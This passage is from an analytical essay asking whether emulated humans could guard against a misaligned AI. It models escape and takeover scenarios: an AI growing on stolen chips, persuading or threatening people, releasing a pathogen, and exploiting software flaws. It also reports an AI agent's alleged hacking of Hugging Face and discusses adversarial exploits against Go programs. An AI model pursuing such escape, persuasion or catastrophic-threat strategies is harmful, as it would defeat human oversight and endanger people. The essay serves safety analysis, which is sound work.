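| More processors | Can consider more things at once within one mind | Mostly gain more copies |
| Better algorithms | Developers can replace the old ones | Nobody knows what to replace |
| New mental modules | Developers can add them | A new module has to fit wiring that nobody designed |
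| Motivation | May never feel boredom or fatigue | Operators can restart a rested copy |
| Cooperation | Copies may have no self-interest | Copies may cooperate no better than people do |
| Sharing a skill | Copies may be able to exchange it as a file | Operators have to copy the whole person |
| Human biases | May be absent | Present from the start |

Emulations do best on the hardware items and worst on those that require changing how a mind works. Sotala noted that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on the mind being easy enough to modify. The last row fits the AI he imagined in 2012 better than current systems, which pick up many human biases by learning from human writing.

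*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, contains a similar list that includes the number of sequential steps a mind can use in a single judgement. Because neurons fire slowly, a brain can't quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it has to do many things in parallel. Running the brain faster shortens each step, but a flash of intuition still contains only about a hundred of them. An AI could use many more.

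Sotala also noted that people tend to predict non-human minds as though they were human, even when told not to. An emulated guard would inherit this habit and might look for anger or greed in an AI that has neither. Sotala thought the AI might partly share this handicap, since it might start without a good model of humans. That looks less likely now that developers train AI on so much human writing.

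### What happened when many people played one strong opponent

Games allow a more direct comparison because they have a winner. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then considered the world's best chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Each side had about a day per move, and the World Team chose its moves by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and volunteers analysed the position on a public forum, with help from chess programs and a group of Russian grandmasters. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players. He won after four months and 62 moves, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

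The World played much better than its average member, mainly because of how it organised itself. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was already the US women's champion, kept a growing tree of suggested moves and the replies that refuted them. This stopped volunteers from repeating each other's work and gave voters a reason to trust the result. Her recommendation won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th, once against the unanimous advice of the other three official analysts. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters who had no such help. Having many players was useful when somebody could collect and test their ideas, but the World still lost. Kasparov could also read the World's plans as it made them, and guards facing an AI would need to keep their plans hidden from it.

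Kasparov was better than the grandmasters helping the World, but not by much. The gap was larger in May 2017, when five world champions at the board game Go played as a team against DeepMind's program AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China. They could discuss every move and had two and a half hours on their main clock, but they resigned after 254 moves. AlphaGo ran on one machine. The same week, it won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, the world's top player.

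Five experts who learned a game from the same tradition may share blind spots that discussion won't remove. But this was a single game, and the players treated it light-heartedly. They had just over a minute of main time per move, which left little time for discussion, and near the end Tang Weixing played almost on his own.

Neither match gave the humans anything like a thousandfold advantage in time. A rough calculation with chess ratings shows what that might be worth. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points below the opponent expects to score

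1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half. A player 1,000 points behind scores about 0.3%. Suppose every doubling of thinking time adds 50 points. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, or 500 points, and raises the score to about 5%. Another thousandfold would bring the players level. The 50 points are an assumption, and the benefit of each doubling probably shrinks as a person runs out of new ideas, so this is a generous estimate for the emulation.

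### Head starts and hidden weaknesses

A weaker player can also win by starting with more resources. In Go, the weaker side may place extra stones on the board before the game. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with five extra stones and then with four, when it was unlikely to beat him on equal terms.

Strong chess programs now give handicaps to grandmasters. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, giving up material or several moves at the start of each, and won the match with one win and three draws. More recent versions of Leela Chess Zero, trained to play a knight down, have beaten grandmasters in fast games. Humans do better in longer games because they have time to find the simple moves that turn an extra knight into a win. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should nearly always win.

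Chess games in which the weaker player starts with extra material are a better model of emulated guards than even games, since the guards may begin with control of the AI's hardware and network connections. A big enough material advantage can make up for worse reasoning. But the guards would have to know how big an advantage they need, and the Komodo match suggests that even experts could underestimate it.

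*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another way for the weaker side to win. The researchers trained a second program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker learned to beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. Its best-known method is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it.

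Human experts learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without computer help during play. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that its creators had not trained it against. Training KataGo to resist the attack did not remove the weakness. The humans needed a tool to find it, but not extra speed or large numbers. The tool had to play repeatedly against a copy of the opponent that did not learn from the games.

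Emulated guards with a copy of an AI could look for such weaknesses in it, but the AI could do the same to them. Anyone who steals an emulation's saved state can restart it a million times to find out which argument works, which is impossible with a biological guard. An argument that persuades one copy would probably persuade the others.

All these games have fixed rules, and both sides see the whole board, take turns and know every legal move. A real AI could act in secret, offer somebody money or use a physical effect that the guards had never considered, and better reasoning should be worth more where there are more unlisted moves to find. But real conflicts also contain obstacles that reasoning alone can't remove. An AI may need a factory, a missing fact or a person's signature, and a guard can unplug a computer without understanding the program running on it, an option the rules of Go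 don't give a player. The games therefore support the claim that gaps in reasoning quality exist and that adding more minds does little to close them, but we can't infer from them who would win outside a game.

### Where AI stood against human experts in 2026

The gap now appears in mathematics as well as in games. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected a set of research-level problems called FrontierMath Tier 4. When Epoch released the set in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch considered the set too easy to measure further progress. Few mathematicians could solve more than a handful of these problems, because each draws on a different specialism.

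Mathematics favours AI because a computer can often check the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. An emulated mathematician would help decide which results matter, but would have little chance of producing them as fast.

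AI is less dependable on long tasks. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimated that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, though METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A 50% success rate is impressive for a day or two of expert work, but if nobody caught the errors between tasks, five such tasks in a row would all succeed only about 3% of the time.

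AI agents have also shown weakness in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the results they judged. Two cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they suggest that, at the time, human experts were still better at judging whether research answered its question. That judgement is much of what an emulated alignment researcher would contribute.

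Emulated humans would have to compete with the AI that exists by the time they are created. AI went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to finishing it in fourteen months, so a human advantage today is weak evidence of one later.

### How each side could improve itself

*Superintelligence 6*, the next post in the reading group's series, gives Bostrom's formula for how quickly a mind improves:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

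Optimisation power is the effort going into improving a mind, and recalcitrance is how hard the mind is to improve. Suppose an AI does its own research, so that its optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI improves exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and the AI improves at a steady rate. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting smarter.

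Which of these applies to AI is still in dispute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that AI systems automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress, by improving AI software, chip technology, or chip production. Emulations would benefit from better or more plentiful chips, but little from better AI software.

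Better software can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a report by US presidential advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Over the same period, an emulated brain would have gained the factor of 1,000 from hardware, along with any speedup from simulating neurons more efficiently. The ratio may not hold for general intelligence, because this is a single problem and probably one where better algorithms help unusually much.

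AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, shows how quickly a redesigned system can improve. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 21 days it had reached the level of the version that beat the five professionals. A program can play Go games quickly and gets a clear result after each one. A system learning to run a company or deceive a guard would get slower and less certain feedback.

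Sotala expected AGI to be easier to modify than an emulation because its designers could build it to be understood and it could read its own design documents. Current AI doesn't fit that description well. Training produces billions of numerical settings that no one fully understands, so an AI can't simply find and correct a flaw by reading them. But its developers can change the design or the training and produce a new model, whereas nobody can redesign a brain and grow the same engineer again, with her memories and loyalties.

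The brain is hard to change because it did not evolve as a set of separable parts. A programmer can often replace a sorting routine without touching the rest of a program, but in a brain the same neurons and chemicals take part in memory, mood and attention, so a change that improves one may harm another. Even the builders of an emulation might not know which parts to change.

### Selecting, training and editing emulations

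The safest way to get better emulations is to scan better candidates. If ability follows a bell curve, the best person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and the best in a million is about 4.8 above. Searching a thousand times more people therefore increases the best candidate's lead over the average by only about half, and the best person who is willing and suitable sets the limit. Parents could raise that limit by selecting embryos for genes associated with intelligence, but the children would have to grow up before anyone could scan them.

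Training could improve emulations further after the most able have been selected. An employer could give one emulation ten subjective years of study and then copy the result, or try a hundred different courses on a hundred copies and keep the best student. This should produce excellent specialists, but it would not combine their skills in one mind, because nobody knows how to merge what two copies have learned. Training also has limits, since many people practise chess for decades without becoming grandmasters.

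Editing could in principle take emulations beyond the human range. In a 2010 paper that Sotala draws on, Carl Shulman suggested altering emulations to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Operators could make thousands of altered copies, test them over a long period and delete those that hadn't improved. They wouldn't need to know why a change works, but they would have to create and delete thousands of what may be people, some of them damaged. An edit that improves reasoning could also change what the emulation values.

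Suppose one edit in a thousand raises performance by 1%, and a fair test of each edit takes one subjective month. Doubling performance would take about 70 successful edits, since 1.01^70 ≈ 2, and so about 70,000 tests, or roughly 5,800 subjective years. A cluster that could run 200 emulations at human speed would need 29 calendar years, and probably longer, because a 1% improvement is hard to distinguish from normal day-to-day variation. If one edit in ten helped, the same cluster would finish in under four months.

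The main question is therefore how often an edit would help. Hanson expects little progress from this kind of trial and error because he thinks brains are fragile and nearly every change to something so complicated makes it worse. Critics point out that people can function after losing half their brain to surgery, and that electrical stimulation seems to improve some narrow abilities. The surgery shows that brains can tolerate damage, but it doesn't show that edits could improve them. The stimulation results are more relevant, though doing better on one laboratory task doesn't imply doing better research.

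A faster method would be to learn which features of the brain make some people reason better and then strengthen those features in an emulation. The emulation might then reason much better than any human. AI developers would also learn what makes a mind intelligent, and they could use that knowledge in a system that doesn't have to remain a particular person.

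## Could emulated humans stop an AI that is already at large?

A misaligned AI is at large once copies of it run on computers that its developers can't find or switch off. The guards have then lost control of its hardware, which was their best way to make up for reasoning less well than the AI. But they may still have many more computers, factories and people on their side than the AI does.

### Copying the rival's strategy

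In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed when the side with most of the resources should expect to keep them. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses has no strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy too, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

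Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could gain about as much influence with an analogous strategy. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and the AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 teams, each with as many resources as the AI, and each team could invest, build and recruit the way the AI does. Each team would then do as well as the AI on average, so people would keep about 99% of the resources. They could do even better by working together to shut the AI down.

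Like the proof about noughts and crosses, this argument shows at most that a good strategy exists, not that anyone can find it. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, objected in the comments that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the AI that people deploy would have learned from an even smarter AI, and so would know as much as the misaligned AIs about which resources are worth having. People in his scenario therefore have aligned AI that can compete with their opponent. Emulated guards would have to do that AI's job themselves, and the quality gap could make them poor substitutes.

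### What the guards have to keep alive

Christiano also gave reasons why the assumption might fail. One is that people have to survive to decide how to use their influence. They need clean air, food and a tolerable climate, while an AI needs only electricity and working machines. It could poison a city's water without harming itself, and the guards couldn't hurt it by doing the same. The emulations also run on computers and might survive such an attack, but they would have failed to protect people.

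The AI also has reason to take bigger risks than the guards. Suppose a weapon gives whoever uses it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of making the Earth uninhabitable. An AI with a 10% chance of winning by other means would raise its chance to 60% by using the weapon, and a ruined Earth is no worse for its goals than deletion. The guards have a 90% chance of winning without the weapon. Using it would lower that to 60% and might kill everyone, so they would be foolish to copy the AI's strategy even though they could.

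The AI might not have to use the weapon. Christiano included threats among his reasons, and an AI that could credibly threaten a catastrophe might get the guards to hand over hardware they could easily have defended. In the argument with 99 teams, the prize is fixed, so whatever one side loses the other gains. Threats work because either side can also destroy the prize, and the guards care more about that than the AI does.

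Simple goals are also easier to pursue. An AI that wants more hardware can measure its progress by counting its chips, but it is hard to measure whether the guards are keeping the world fit for people who haven't yet decided what they want. If the guards' employer rated them by the number of rogue copies they deleted, they could improve their score by shutting down computers that hospitals need. Simple goals make cooperation easier too. Copies of the AI might all want the same thing, while the 99 human teams would be governments and companies, each hoping that somebody else would pay for the shutdown.

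### When more investment helps the defender

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. This matters here because emulations and AI would let both attackers and defenders do far more work.

They described a conflict with a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. In their models of ground invasions and some computer attacks, raising both investments together helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both armies are small and the border is long, the defender leaves gaps, and the attacker can concentrate its soldiers at one of them. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, and the attacker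 can't usefully crowd any more into one place.

Garfinkel and Dafoe gave four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full defence at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

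Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way before they can form a complete wall. In a simple model of this case,

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose P is 90% and Q is 100%. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one expected hit, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. Here growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

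### Computer attacks

An attacker can use a software flaw to break into a computer if the defender hasn't found and repaired it. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled a system with N flaws, where each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 100 flaws and equal effort, the numbers look like this:

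| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If the guards and the AI both improve from finding 10 of 100 flaws to finding 50, the guards are worse off, because the AI finds more flaws that they missed. Equal improvement helps the guards only when they get close to finding all 100. An AI that needs just one flaw is harder to stop. If the guards have found 90, the AI has to find 10 to expect one that they missed, and if they have found 99, it has to find all 100.

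A head start helps the guards a lot in this model. Suppose each side can find ten flaws a month. If both start together, the AI has about nine usable flaws after a month. If the guards have already spent nine months finding and repairing flaws, they will have missed only about one of the first ten the AI finds.

The quality gap could stop the guards from ever finding all the flaws. If ten of the hundred are of a kind that no human mind recognises, the guards can find at most ninety, however many copies they run, and the AI can still use the other ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. The guards might therefore do better if they searched with a program similar to the AI, provided they could trust it, than if they used only human methods.

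The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers create as they write more software, and it treats finding a flaw as the same as repairing it. A guard with a large speed-up could write a repair in seconds, but a power company might wait months for a safe moment to install it. A long head start therefore seems more useful than a large speed-up, because it would give owners time to install the repairs.

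### Engineered pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. Their second condition, that the defender can fully defend every point, is hard to meet with vaccines, since each one covers only a few diseases. Clean indoor air and good masks make it easier to meet, because they work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. The defender also doesn't need to protect everybody from a contagious disease. If each infected person would normally infect five others, measures that block more than 80% of transmission bring that number below one, and the outbreak shrinks.

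Thinking faster may help little once an outbreak has begun, as the development of Moderna's covid vaccine shows. Moderna settled on the vaccine's design about two days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020. The US regulator authorised it in December, after the company had tested it on thousands of people. An emulated team thinking a thousand times faster could have cut the two days to three minutes, but the trials would have taken just as long.

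Suppose an AI releases a pathogen and infections double every four days. A hundred people are infected when the guards notice, and they need 100 days to test, make and deliver a vaccine. That is 25 doublings, which would bring infections to 3.4 billion if nothing else slowed the outbreak. Saving two days on the vaccine's design would reduce that total by about 30%. Noticing the outbreak 20 days earlier, when about three people were infected, would reduce the total to about 105 million.

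Optimists point out that earlier technologies raised similar fears. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) begins with an imagined argument in which one person fears AI-designed bioweapons and another replies that AI can make a vaccine. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Tabarrok notes that both attack and defence have improved enormously in biology and computing over the last century without the balance moving much. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that the conflict deaths he uses as evidence do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how many people want to attack and whether they fear retaliation.

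That reply matters more for a misaligned AI, which might want to kill people and might not fear retaliation. The steady historical average also comes only from disasters that humanity survived. The record is good evidence that defenders usually catch up eventually, but the guards may have only one chance.

### Persuasion

An AI at large can ask people for help. It could offer an engineer money, frighten an official or convince a voter that the guards are the real danger. Christiano worried that people might give resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If enough people did that, the guards would lose their advantage in resources even if the AI never beat them in a fight.

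Defending against persuasion is more like missile defence than software repair, because a warning makes a person harder to persuade but doesn't make them immune, as a repair removes a flaw. Suppose 10,000 people could each give the AI access to a large cluster, and it has a 1% chance of persuading each of them. If a warning from the guards prevents nine out of ten successes, the AI would still persuade ten people on average. If twice as many people had access and the guards warned all of them, it would persuade twenty on average.

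The guards would do better by making each person the AI persuades less useful to it. If two people had to approve any access, and the AI's chances of persuading them were independent, it would have a one in a million chance with each pair. With 5,000 pairs, its chance of getting access would be about 0.5%. Real pairs would be less safe, because an argument that persuades one colleague may well persuade the other.

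Emulated guards could also use the AI's methods, running thousands of copies of themselves to talk to people one at a time and telling each person whatever worked. But if they manipulated people into supporting them, those people would no longer be deciding for themselves what the guards should protect. The guards would gain influence but reduce the flexibility Christiano wanted to preserve.

### Equal numbers at a thousand times the cost

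Christiano's 99% is a share of resources, but the guards can't turn their resources into workers as cheaply as the AI can. The earlier estimates were 10^15 operations a second to match a brain's performance and 10^18 for an optimistic emulation. If an AI worker needs the first amount and an equally able emulation needs the second, the emulation costs 1,000 times as much computing power to run. In general,

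guards ÷ AI workers = (guards' hardware ÷ AI's hardware) ÷ cost ratio

so with a cost ratio of 1,000, the guards need 1,000 times as much hardware as the AI for equal numbers at equal speed. If the AI has more than about 0.1% of all the hardware, it outnumbers them. With 99% of the hardware against the AI's 1%, the guards would still have only one emulation for every ten AI workers.

Early detection matters because the AI can grow. Suppose the world has a million suitable chips, and that an AI worker needs one chip while an emulation needs a thousand. The AI starts with 100 stolen chips and doubles that number every week, while the guards use all the remaining chips.

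| Weeks since the AI escaped | AI workers | Emulated guards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 999 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 987 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 898 |

The guards outnumber the AI ten to one at the start, but after seven weeks the AI outnumbers them thirteen to one, even though it still has only 1.3% of the chips.

These figures are optimistic for the guards, because hospitals, banks and everyone else would have to give up their chips. Memory could reduce the number of guards further, since a million H100 chips would hold only ten emulations, though each might run at a hundred times human speed. An AI worker might fit on a few scattered machines, but an emulation would need thousands of chips close together, which limits the hardware the guards can use.

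Fortunately for the guards, they don't have to match the AI worker for worker. They have to shut down its computers faster than it gets new ones. If its hardware grows by a factor g each week and the guards then shut down a fraction r of it, the AI shrinks only if

g × (1 − r) < 1

An AI that doubles every week shrinks only if the guards shut down more than half of its hardware each week. If they shut down 75%, it halves each week. An AI with 100 chips would then fall below one chip in seven weeks, and an AI with 12,800 chips would take fourteen.

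The last few chips might be the hardest to find, and a single surviving copy could start growing again. A head start would let the guards list the world's large clusters and agree with the owners on how to disconnect them. That would raise r, but adding more guards may not if they don't know where to look.

### Speed helps once there is a signal

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were behind a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. For an emulated guard, a week would last nearly two subjective years at a hundredfold speed-up and 19 at a thousandfold. The guard could use that time to study computer security from the beginning, but it couldn't investigate an attack it had no reason to suspect.

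The time between an attack and the end of the response is roughly

delay before a signal + thinking time ÷ speed-up + time to act

Suppose the signal takes seven days to arrive, the investigation takes ten hours of thinking, and the owners take a day to disconnect the affected machines. At human speed, the response ends after eight days and ten hours. With a thousandfold speed-up, it ends after eight days and 36 seconds. If the signal arrived within an hour, the response would end within a day and eleven hours, even at human speed.

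Running the guards faster can shorten the delay if the evidence is already in a log that nobody has read. But if no computer recorded the activity, or the record belongs to a company that doesn't share it, the guards have to wait for the damage to become visible, however fast they run.

### Victory, defeat and standoff

The guards are most likely to stop the AI if they find it while it is small and it depends on hardware they can locate and legally disconnect. They also need to remove its copies faster than it makes new ones, before it can do irreparable harm. Under those conditions, they could stop even an AI that reasons better than they do.

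Emulated humans would probably lose if the AI grew unnoticed until it had enough workers to stay ahead of them. But the AI might also win with few workers, by releasing a pathogen that spread before anyone noticed or by persuading the few people who control the clusters. In either case, the emulated humans could control 99% of the world's computers and still be unable to save the people they were protecting.

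A standoff is possible if neither side can destroy the other without unacceptable losses. The AI might control a few data centres in a country that protects it, while the guards control nearly everything else. If it still needed people to run power stations and make chips, it would have a reason not to kill them. Once robots could do that work, its threats would become more credible, and the guards would have less to bargain with.

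Time could also favour the AI, because people have to use some of their resources to live. Christiano thought that people might suffer a one-time loss from caring less about the long term. If they set aside half of their 99% for current needs and earned the same return on the rest as the AI earned on its 1%, they would still hold about 98% of the invested resources. But the loss could compound. If both sides earned 10% a year, and the AI reinvested everything while people spent half of their earnings, the AI would catch up in about a century, or sooner if it kept improving its own software.

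## What if the emulation itself is flawed?

To stop an AI that has escaped, emulated guards would need access to most of the world's big computers and the authority to shut them down. A guard with unsafe judgement or values could use that access to seize power instead. A guard might be unsafe because its operators made a bad copy or copied the wrong person, or because the emulation became dangerous later.

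### Five ways an emulation could become dangerous

The scan or the model can miss something important. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher davidad gave about 70% odds that the proteins in neurons' membranes would block his plan for a human emulation. These proteins shape a neuron's signals, and images of the wiring don't show how many of each kind a neuron has. He gave about 30% odds that glia would block the plan. Glia are the brain cells that aren't neurons, and they may affect how the brain learns.

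If the missing detail garbled the emulation's speech, its operators would notice within minutes, but mistakes in how it learns are harder to see. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, notes that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, while a tiny change to one enzyme measurably affects how a person thinks. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone who has taken a strange drug for years. For example, if frightening experiences left too weak a trace in an emulated engineer, she would seem normal in her first week but become more reckless over the next ten years.

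An accurate copy of an unsuitable person is dangerous from the start. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, cites Joseph Stalin as a human who was not aligned with other humans, and a perfect emulation of him would be no better. Operators can review decades of a candidate's behavior before the scan, but that record may only show how the person acts when others can fire or arrest them. The best candidate may also refuse the scan, because it would kill them by destroying the brain.

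Isolation or power can also damage an emulation that was sound at first. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation would normally care about the person it came from, unless it is tortured, forced to work without reward, or run 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. An emulation running that fast could hardly hold a conversation with a biological person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) treats unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that deserve moral consideration as two separate dangers. With emulations, mistreatment could cause misalignment, since an abused person has a reason to rebel.

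The effects of power on an emulation are harder to test than the effects of isolation. An emulated guard might start by blocking dangerous experiments, then move on to merely suspicious ones, and eventually block journalists who criticise the guards. Operators could simulate isolation in an early test, but they can't give an emulation real power while they still control the off switch, and the emulation may know that they do.

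Value drift can happen without any mistreatment. A guard might start by believing that people should decide things for themselves, then watch them choose badly for 300 subjective years and come to see their freedom as an obstacle. No human has lived long enough to show whether people would endorse such changes in themselves. In *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that people usually endorse the ways their values change. Another replied that this is mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. The second commenter could also imagine finding their own values horrifying after hundreds of years of drift.

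Suppose a guard has a 1% chance in each subjective year of changing in a dangerous way. Its chance of staying safe for 400 years is

0.99^400 ≈ 0.02

Operators could discover this risk fairly easily by running 200 copies for six months each, because they would expect to see one go wrong. But if the change took 40 years to build up, all 200 copies would pass, and the operators would have to run a single copy for 40 subjective years to detect it. According to the memo, emulations will probably run at most about five times faster than a human, so that test would take at least about eight calendar years.

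Editing can change an emulation's values along with its abilities. An edit might help a guard concentrate by making it care less about other people's distress. The guard would then score higher at reading logs, so the edit would look like an improvement on a test of ability. According to the memo, even small chemical changes alter people's personalities, and making someone much smarter would take a far larger change. Operators who try thousands of edits and keep the ones that improve performance would have little reason to check what else those edits did.

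### Why clans that accept deletion could win

A population's values can also change when no individual's do, because some emulations make more copies than others. In a 2024 talk on value drift, which Rao summarises, Avramidou used natural selection to ask which emulations would benefit in the long run, and what incentives they might have to copy or sacrifice themselves. Shulman had earlier argued, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to die for the group's shared aims.

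Shulman's argument starts with productivity. An owner could start a fresh copy from a well-rested saved state for every short job and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. Most people would try to escape such an arrangement, but the members of a superorganism would accept it.

Deletion also frees hardware for experiments with training and editing. Some successful methods would work only on that person's brain, so rival clans couldn't copy them, and the clan's lead would grow with each round of experiments.

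Competition then drives out ordinary emulations. Suppose a computer that runs one emulation rents for $10 an hour, and an ordinary emulation does $10 worth of work in that time. A superorganism gets $12 of work from the same computer, so it keeps renting more computers until the rent reaches $12. Ordinary emulations now lose $2 an hour and can no longer afford to run. If superorganisms began as 1% of the population and their numbers grew 20% faster than everyone else's each month, they would make up half the population in about two years.

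Shulman thought some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. He cited a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that you would survive, and slightly fewer thought you would die. As he acknowledged, the survey question was about a successor, not a copy that already exists alongside you. But people can accept death for their values, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want those selves to care about each other, so it might agree to training that made its copies more loyal.

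After that, saved states would keep the clan loyal. The owner could test one saved state thoroughly, with interviews, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Every copy made from it would start with the loyalties that passed the test, and the clan would delete the copy before its experiences could change those loyalties much.

Shulman describes a war in which one side can destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. For ordinary people, attacking would mean a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses by starting new copies as it built new hardware. It would have to grow tenfold to recover, which takes a little over three doublings, or about seven weeks if its economy doubles every two weeks. It could therefore rationally start a war that nobody else would. Any biological people living among the attackers would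 have no saved states, so those killed could not be restored, and the guards would have failed to protect them despite winning the war.

### The same loyalty could enforce a treaty or a dictatorship

Two countries that distrust each other may both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants to let in the other's inspectors, who might steal military secrets. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The team members would run inside software that anyone could examine, send only short public messages, and each have an independent way to raise an alarm. After they had reported any violation, the operators would restore them to a state saved before the inspection, so they would remember nothing they had seen. If the method worked, it would solve one of the hardest problems in prevention, which is checking that rival countries comply.

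A government could also staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and assign a copy to watch every resident. Shulman wrote that it could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators normally risk having their soldiers refuse an order, but an army of copies that had already passed a test of obedience would remove that risk.

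Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier for a single authority to control the world, which raises the risk of rule by an authority with terrible values. But they would lower the risk of endless competition, in which clans have to adopt ever more dangerous edits to keep up. He recommended shaping the character of the first emulations carefully, since later ones might descend from them.

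### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to establish and achieve less than Shulman assumed. Teams and firms often enforce loyalty, but nations do so much less often, and the world hardly ever. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination. Two copies of a guard might both want to protect a hospital but disagree about whether to cut its power because they have seen different evidence.

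The historical pattern is weaker evidence for emulations than for people, because no firm has ever employed a thousand exact copies of its most loyal employee or reset them all each evening to their state that morning. The point about evidence applies better to emulations, since copies begin to learn different things as soon as they start different jobs.

Hanson's best objection is about learning. If a clan only runs short-lived copies of one mind, it gives up most of what they learn. If it lets them specialise, nobody may know how to merge them back into one mind, and the copy that does best on average may do each job worse than a specialist would. Suppose an investigator needs 40 hours to learn the details of a case. If the clan deletes every copy after 50 hours, each spends only a fifth of its time on new work. If the clan waits 2,000 hours, that share rises to 98%, but each copy has had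 a working year in which to change its mind. Shulman suggested saving a new state after the learning, but that state would include any change the learning had made to the investigator's values, so the clan would have to test it again.

The trade-off is therefore mild for guards who read logs, since each log is a short job that requires less independent thought, and a clan can keep these guards loyal most easily. It is severe for alignment researchers, who need years of accumulated knowledge.

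Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of a superorganism cheaply. Before its creation, a copy could agree that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can't pay for itself. Society would need property rights anyway, to stop one clan from stealing from another or enslaving it. This arrangement works well for emulated accountants, who would be subject to courts, but less well for guards who control the hardware that the courts run on, because nobody could enforce the guards' contracts.

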